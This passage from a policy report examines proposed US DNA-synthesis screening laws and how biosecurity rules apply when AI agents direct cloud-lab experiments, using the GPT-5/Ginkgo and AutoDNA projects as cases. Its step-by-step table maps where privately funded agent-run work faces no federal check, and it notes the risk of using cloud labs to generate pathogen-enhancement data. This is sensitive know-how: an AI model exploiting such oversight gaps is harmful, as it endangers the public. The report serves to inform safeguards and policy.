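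Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 29 January 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to issue binding rules for "covered providers," meaning companies or people who synthesize and sell nucleic acids to customers in the United States, or who sell synthesis equipment to them, whether as manufacturers or resellers. It is debatable whether the definition covers a cloud lab that ships no DNA. The rules would apply to a foreign company's sales to an American laboratory but not to an American company's sales to foreign customers. The definition also seems to exclude firms that resell DNA without making it.

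Covered providers would have to screen orders against a list of sequences of concern and verify who their customers are and whether they are legitimate. The bill goes further than the 2026 Policy, as NTI and CITI Program describe it, in several respects:

- Providers would send information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, run by Commerce or an independent organization, that looks for related orders across companies. This would respond to Esvelt's worry about customers who use several suppliers.
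- Commerce would need a fast procedure for adding sequences to the list provisionally, and the public could propose additions.
- Auditors would check providers and test them at random intervals. A provider that failed would have a grace period to correct the problem before losing its approved status.
- Anyone who receives federal funds, in any field, could buy synthesis products only from a compliant provider.

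To limit the burden of screening, the bill would also let providers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and skip customer screening for products that are clearly harmless. Commerce would have to review the rules at least every two years.

S. 3741 would replace only those earlier federal screening guidelines that are voluntary, which clearly include HHS's guidance. The 2026 Policy is mandatory for grantees, so the bill probably wouldn't replace it. The bill's rules and the Policy could then both be in force, each with its own list of sequences. Merging the lists should be easier because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but the bill doesn't require a merger.

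H.R. 10197 is the closest counterpart in the House. Its official title, listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), describes a bill to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce," which suggests rules for the trade itself instead of conditions on grants. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. PolicySoup's listing includes neither an enforcing agency nor penalties. Severance and Jordan think both bills have strengths and want the sponsors to combine them.

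H.R. 3029 is the most modest bill and has advanced the furthest. Representatives Andrea Salinas and Rich McCormick introduced it in April 2025. The House passed it on 20 July 2026 under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to BillTrack50. The bill directs NIST to research better screening methods, secure ways to manage databases of dangerous sequences, and standards for checking whether a provider conforms. NIST would also convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers. Representative Brian Babin, who managed the bill on the floor, told the House that it "does not create a new regulatory regime."

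| | 2026 Policy | S. 3741 | H.R. 3029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must screen | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded life scientists | Companies and people that make and sell synthetic nucleic acids, or sell synthesis equipment, to US customers | Nobody |
| Who checks | NIST verifies Screeners and tests suppliers; HHS lists approved suppliers | Commerce, through audits and random tests | NIST develops standards but inspects no one |
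| Who enforces | Federal agencies, through funding and the False Claims Act | The Attorney General, through civil suits | No enforcement |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility, fraud liability | Court orders; damages up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for an organization | None |

H.R. 3029 could still help with NIST's funding problem by authorizing $5 million a year for the agency's screening work from 2027 through 2031. But the money would come out of sums Congress has already authorized for NIST, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The bill directs the money to research and standards, but the 2026 Policy also requires NIST to test suppliers and verify Screeners.

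### Funding conditions or rules for everyone

The main advantage of a funding condition is that a president can impose one without Congress. But a later administration can also revise the 2026 Policy without Congress, just as this one replaced the Framework, and the Policy provides for a review at least every four years. A statute would last longer and would apply to the suppliers that a funding condition does not cover.

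Competition is another argument for covering private buyers. According to Severance and Jordan, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. A funding condition protects responsible firms in the federally funded part of the market, but they can still lose private customers to cheaper rivals. This helps explain why major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the entire US market. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, supports mandatory rules in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

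Industry support may also reflect self-interest. An established company that already screens loses little from a mandate and may gain if the mandate burdens smaller competitors. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of screening policy. Hovde and colleagues reply that uniform standards are a defense against capture. Their argument is persuasive if small firms can meet the standards by using an outside Screener, but less so if every firm has to build its own compliance department. S. 3741 lets Commerce decide which kind of standards to set.

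The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also support mandatory screening and recordkeeping. They signed an open letter of 3 June 2026 calling for both, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the text, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists these signatories. FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a think tank that helped organize the letter. The AI executives' signatures carry some weight because their companies test what their models can do in biology. However, a mandate on DNA sellers costs AI companies nothing and places the safeguard in another industry.

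A law for the American market would still not cover the rest of the world. Gronvall also objects to the 2026 Policy for this reason. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful, arguing that even without a treaty, foreign companies might adopt American screening standards to keep selling to American customers. S. 3741 would create that incentive because it covers foreign sellers, but it would do little about foreign companies with no American customers.

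Like the cloud lab bills, all three will lapse unless they become law by 3 January 2027. H.R. 3029 needs only Senate passage and the President's signature, but if it misses that date, the House will have to pass it again. Severance and Jordan already want the next Congress to enact a combined bill early in its term. Even then, if the bill kept S. 3741's one-year deadline, Commerce's rules might not be due until 2028. By then, the 2026 Policy would have been in full force for several months and would still not cover private buyers.

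## Which rules apply when an AI agent uses a cloud lab

Officials wrote the screening rules for a buyer who receives DNA and works with it in a laboratory. An AI agent that uses a cloud lab may never receive DNA, because it sends instructions and gets back data while the lab handles the material. Two projects published in 2026 came close to this arrangement, though people still did much of the work in both.

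### GPT-5 at Ginkgo's cloud lab

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud lab in Boston, announced that GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, had directed about 36,000 experiments and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. The experiments used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing cells. DNA encoding the protein goes into a mixture of the contents of broken-open bacteria and many other ingredients, and GPT-5 was used to find a cheaper mixture.

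In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 write a file specifying the mixtures for a plate of 384 small wells. Software compared the file with a fixed template of permitted reagents, volumes and controls, and turned valid designs into instructions for the robots. The robots mixed, incubated and measured the samples, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the best published one, and yielded 27 percent more protein per liter. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the earlier benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

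Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols, prepared the bacterial extract, and loaded and unloaded supplies. After the third round they changed the DNA design and improved the extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but because of these changes it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the model. The 40 percent figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed human oversight, and that OpenAI and Ginkgo demonstrated the savings on only one protein.

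The fixed template is the part of the design most relevant to biosecurity, because an agent that can only combine approved ingredients has few opportunities to do harm. GPT-5 could not buy a new material or write its own laboratory procedure. It proposed more than 20 additional reagents, but staff decided which ones to obtain. Smith and colleagues present the template as a way to keep designs valid and physically possible, not as a biosecurity measure.

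### AutoDNA in Shanghai

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives its AI agents more control. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026, and *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. A user types a request in ordinary language, and one agent designs a procedure with help from others that search the literature and check which reagents are in stock. Other agents write code for the instruments, run it and report the results. If the results fall short, the system revises the procedure.

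In the longest demonstration, the agents stored a 46-byte Stephen Hawking quotation in DNA. They encoded the text, made 78 short strands, preserved and sequenced them, and recovered the text exactly. In the 2025 version this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments. In the *Nature* version it took 11,382 steps, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. AutoDNA also found a cancer-related mutation in a DNA sample, matching an earlier clinical test, according to InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026). Running several procedures at once made the work 3.2 times faster, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026).

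Wu and colleagues write that people only replenished reagents during the storage run. Turner (2026) writes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that, according to the *Nature* paper, people built and configured the lab, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, adds that the demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals, and do not establish that a novice could do dangerous work. The strands in the 2025 version were eight nucleotides long, far too short to be a gene.

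American funding conditions do not bind a laboratory in Shanghai that takes no American money. But an American cloud lab could work the way AutoDNA did, making DNA on site and giving the user a result instead of shipping the DNA.

### A harmless experiment in five steps

Suppose a private American start-up wants to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply. Its AI agent opens an account at a cloud lab, obtains DNA encoding the protein, submits a protocol, has the lab run it and receives the data. The table shows which federal biosecurity rules apply at each step. The third column assumes that a federal life-sciences grant pays for the work and that the 2026 Policy is in full force, as it will be from October 2027. The last column assumes that the project involves a select agent, which this one does not. Entries marked "reading" are interpretations of the rules, not official rulings.

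| Step | Private start-up | Federally funded | Select agent involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an account | No duty on the lab to verify the customer (reading) | A lab that supplies DNA must verify the customer; unclear for one that only runs experiments (reading) | The lab must register with the government before holding the agent |
| Obtains DNA | No duty to screen the order; HHS guidance is voluntary | The DNA must come from an approved supplier, which verifies the customer and has orders of 50 nucleotides or more screened | If the DNA is itself a select agent, as some viral genomes are, only registered laboratories may receive it |
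| Submits a protocol | No required biosecurity review (reading) | Review if the work falls under the July 2026 policy on high-risk research; many institutions with NIH money also have biosafety committees | Certain experiments need federal approval |
| Has it run | No specific biosecurity rule (reading) | Any safety conditions in the grant | Only a registered lab may do the work, with staff who have passed background checks |
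| Receives data | Export controls if controlled technical information goes abroad | The same, plus any terms on data in the grant | The same; select agent rules cover the material, not ordinary results (reading) |

The private start-up may therefore complete all five steps without any federal biosecurity check. This matters little for a fluorescent protein, and many companies would screen the DNA order anyway. However, Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

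Federal funding makes the most difference at the second step, the purchase of DNA, which the 2026 Policy governs. Most of the remaining safeguards depend on the type of research or the terms of the grant. If the work involves a select agent, different rules apply at nearly every step, whoever funds it. But the select agent rules require individual people to be cleared for access. Whether someone directing robots from another city has access to what the robots handle is a matter of interpretation, and an AI agent cannot undergo a background check.

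### Labs that make DNA and return only data

The 2024 Framework covered cloud labs only as distributors of synthetic nucleic acids. On a plain reading, its duties did not apply to a lab that made DNA, used it up in a customer's experiment and sent back only measurements. S. 3741, the Senate screening bill, would leave the same gap.

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, defines a covered provider as a person who "synthesizes and sells synthetic nucleic acids to persons in the United States," or who supplies synthesis equipment to them. A cloud lab that makes DNA on site plainly synthesizes it. Whether the lab also sells it is open to at least two readings:

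- On the narrow reading, the lab sells an experiment. The DNA is something it uses along the way, and the customer never owns or receives it.
- On the broad reading, the customer pays for the DNA as part of the service. The bill's word is "sells," not "ships," and a sale does not always require delivery.

The narrow reading seems more natural when the customer pays one price for a set of measurements. The broad reading is stronger if the lab charges separately for the DNA or stores it for the customer's later use. It would be odd for a biosecurity duty to depend on how a lab bills its customers. Congress could avoid this by also covering anyone who synthesizes nucleic acids for use on a customer's behalf. The Commerce Department could try to do the same by regulation, but a court might hold the department to the narrower wording.

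The bill could still affect such a lab through its equipment. A company that sells the lab a benchtop synthesizer would be a covered provider and would have to verify the lab's identity and legitimacy. The bill does not specify whether the machine must later check each sequence. The 2026 Policy requires a check before each job, but a lab with no federal money does not have to buy a compliant machine.

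Neither S. 3741 nor the 2026 Policy, as NTI and CITI Program describe it, requires anyone to review the protocol. Both focus on the sequence and the buyer. A supplier may ask what an order is for, particularly if the sequence is flagged, but the experiment can pose risks that are not apparent from the sequence. None of the federal rules in the table clearly requires a protocol review for privately funded work without select agents.

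The bill also requires providers "to verify the identity and legitimacy of customers" but does not define a customer. The most sensible reading is that the customer is the start-up, since software cannot sign a contract in its own right or be sued. This gives the authorities someone to hold responsible, but a provider could verify the start-up once, and the agent could then place many orders that no employee has read. The bill does not require a provider to find out whether software is placing an order, nor does it require a named person to approve the order.

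The customer's identity is less clear when the cloud lab buys the DNA from another company. The seller's customer would ordinarily be the lab, so the seller could verify a reputable lab without learning about the start-up. Asking whether the material will go to a third party, as the 2024 Framework required for some orders, might not reveal the start-up either, because the start-up receives only data.

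Two parts of S. 3741 could lead to clearer rules, though neither mentions cloud labs or AI agents. OSTP would have 90 days after enactment to assess federal biosecurity oversight, including gaps in agencies' authority. NIST would create a "governance sandbox" for testing oversight methods with companies and outside experts.

### Export controls on remote experiments

The example is harder to resolve if the start-up is abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) considers cloud labs a new business model that makes export controls harder to apply. It is concerned about both chemical and biological weapons, and notes that the companies and groups working in biotechnology have become more diverse.

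Part of the difficulty is that a foreign customer can use an American lab's instruments and receive only a file, so no equipment or biological material has to cross a border. Export controls also cover some technical information, so the file could require a license, but measurements from an ordinary protein experiment probably would not. The lab would have to decide whether a license is needed for each customer and type of result, possibly before it knows what the experiment will find.

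Export controls matter more here because S. 3741 might not cover an American cloud lab's work for a foreign client, even under the broad reading of "sells."

### How large the risk is

Turner argued in an Asia Times article that the rules for biological research do not account for AI-driven automation, and that the rules for AI do not specifically address its use in biology. The article predates the 2026 Policy, but its criticism of the biological research rules still holds for private work. The group that the White House set up in July to monitor AI in biology partly addresses the criticism of the AI rules.

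How much this matters depends partly on whether the need for hands-on skill is still an obstacle for would-be attackers. Turner describes two studies with different results. In one, by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, people with little biology experience were four times as accurate on biosecurity-related tasks with help from language models. In the other, led by the research nonprofit Active Site, AI help did not significantly change whether novices completed a full virus-production workflow in a laboratory, although the group with AI did better on most individual tasks.

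These results are compatible if models help people understand a procedure more than they help them carry it out. A cloud lab could then make a large difference, because its robots supply some of the practical skill that novices lack. This is an inference, since neither study, as Turner describes it, gave novices a cloud lab.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* (early 2026) argues that the danger from cloud labs is smaller than it sounds, because few exist, their contracts are expensive, and their staff question clients about the work. It describes contract research organizations as a more important route to misuse and does not rank cloud labs among the top biological risks.

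Scarcity and cost are good reasons not to treat cloud labs as an emergency, but both could change as NSF's program opens more labs to remote users. The argument about staff depends on how a lab operates. Ginkgo's employees wrote the protocols for the GPT-5 project, so they knew what every experiment involved. AutoDNA's designers set out to remove that involvement. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist whom Turner quotes, objected that "you're not in the loop" after setting up an operation there.

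The post's most useful point for policy is its comparison with contract research organizations. Their staff can do types of work that few robots can, and an AI agent could hire them by email. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described their business as essentially a labor-intensive manual service, even where machines helped. Employees who handle each job have more chances to notice something odd, but, as at a cloud lab, no rule would require a review of the protocol from the private start-up in the example. A law limited to highly automated labs would therefore miss much of the market, while one that applied to anyone running biological experiments for paying clients would cover both cloud labs and contract research organizations.

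Like Hopkins, the post's author sees a real risk that someone could use a cloud lab to generate data for making pathogens more dangerous. The scale of the Ginkgo project, which produced almost 150,000 harmless data points in six months, makes the concern easier to understand. Screening DNA orders does little to reduce this risk if the starting material is already in the lab or is not synthetic.

### Checking customers and experiments

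The forum post still recommends adopting safeguards now, while the risk is low, because automation will improve. RAND, a research organization, surveyed 15 cloud lab organizations and likewise urged common safeguards. The disagreement is therefore more about urgency than about what labs should do.

In a commentary that *Nature* published with the AutoDNA paper, James Zou called for labs to screen experiments before running them. Turner reports that Zou distinguishes biosecurity from operational safety. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation, which can catch a missing sample or an impossible movement. An experiment can pass that test and still be dangerous, so someone has to assess its purpose and likely results separately.

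Reviewing a whole protocol is harder than checking a sequence against a list. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype, built at a hackathon, that converts protocols from different labs into a common format and applies a set of rules to the complete workflow. Gault's reason for checking the complete workflow is that a reviewer who looks at one reagent or step at a time may miss what the steps do together. A working system would need agreed rules and evidence about how often it missed dangerous experiments or stopped harmless ones.

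Checking customers would help where the content of an experiment is hard to judge. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of customer checks for biological AI tools, modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. It argues that filtering a model's output works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. The same reasoning supports customer checks at cloud labs. These checks are weaker when a legitimate customer's agent does something the customer did not intend, so they do not replace review of the experiment.

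Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, accepts that the lab would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. Turner would add records of who authorized the work, and tests of what people can do with the complete system of model, software and robots, which a test of the model's written answers alone would not measure.

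Requiring a person to approve every experiment would slow the rapid cycles that make these labs useful. A person could instead approve a project with a stated goal and fixed lists of materials and procedures. The agent could work freely within those limits and would need new approval to go beyond them. Ginkgo's template already worked much like this, though for a different purpose. The arrangement suits projects that search for the best version of a known process better than open-ended research, where the agent would keep reaching the limits and requesting new approval.

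If a careful lab turns a client away, the client can try a less careful lab. The forum post therefore calls for shared standards, industry groups and legislation as well as checks by individual labs. NSF could set these standards for the labs it funds, but imposing them on labs that take no federal money would probably require a new law.
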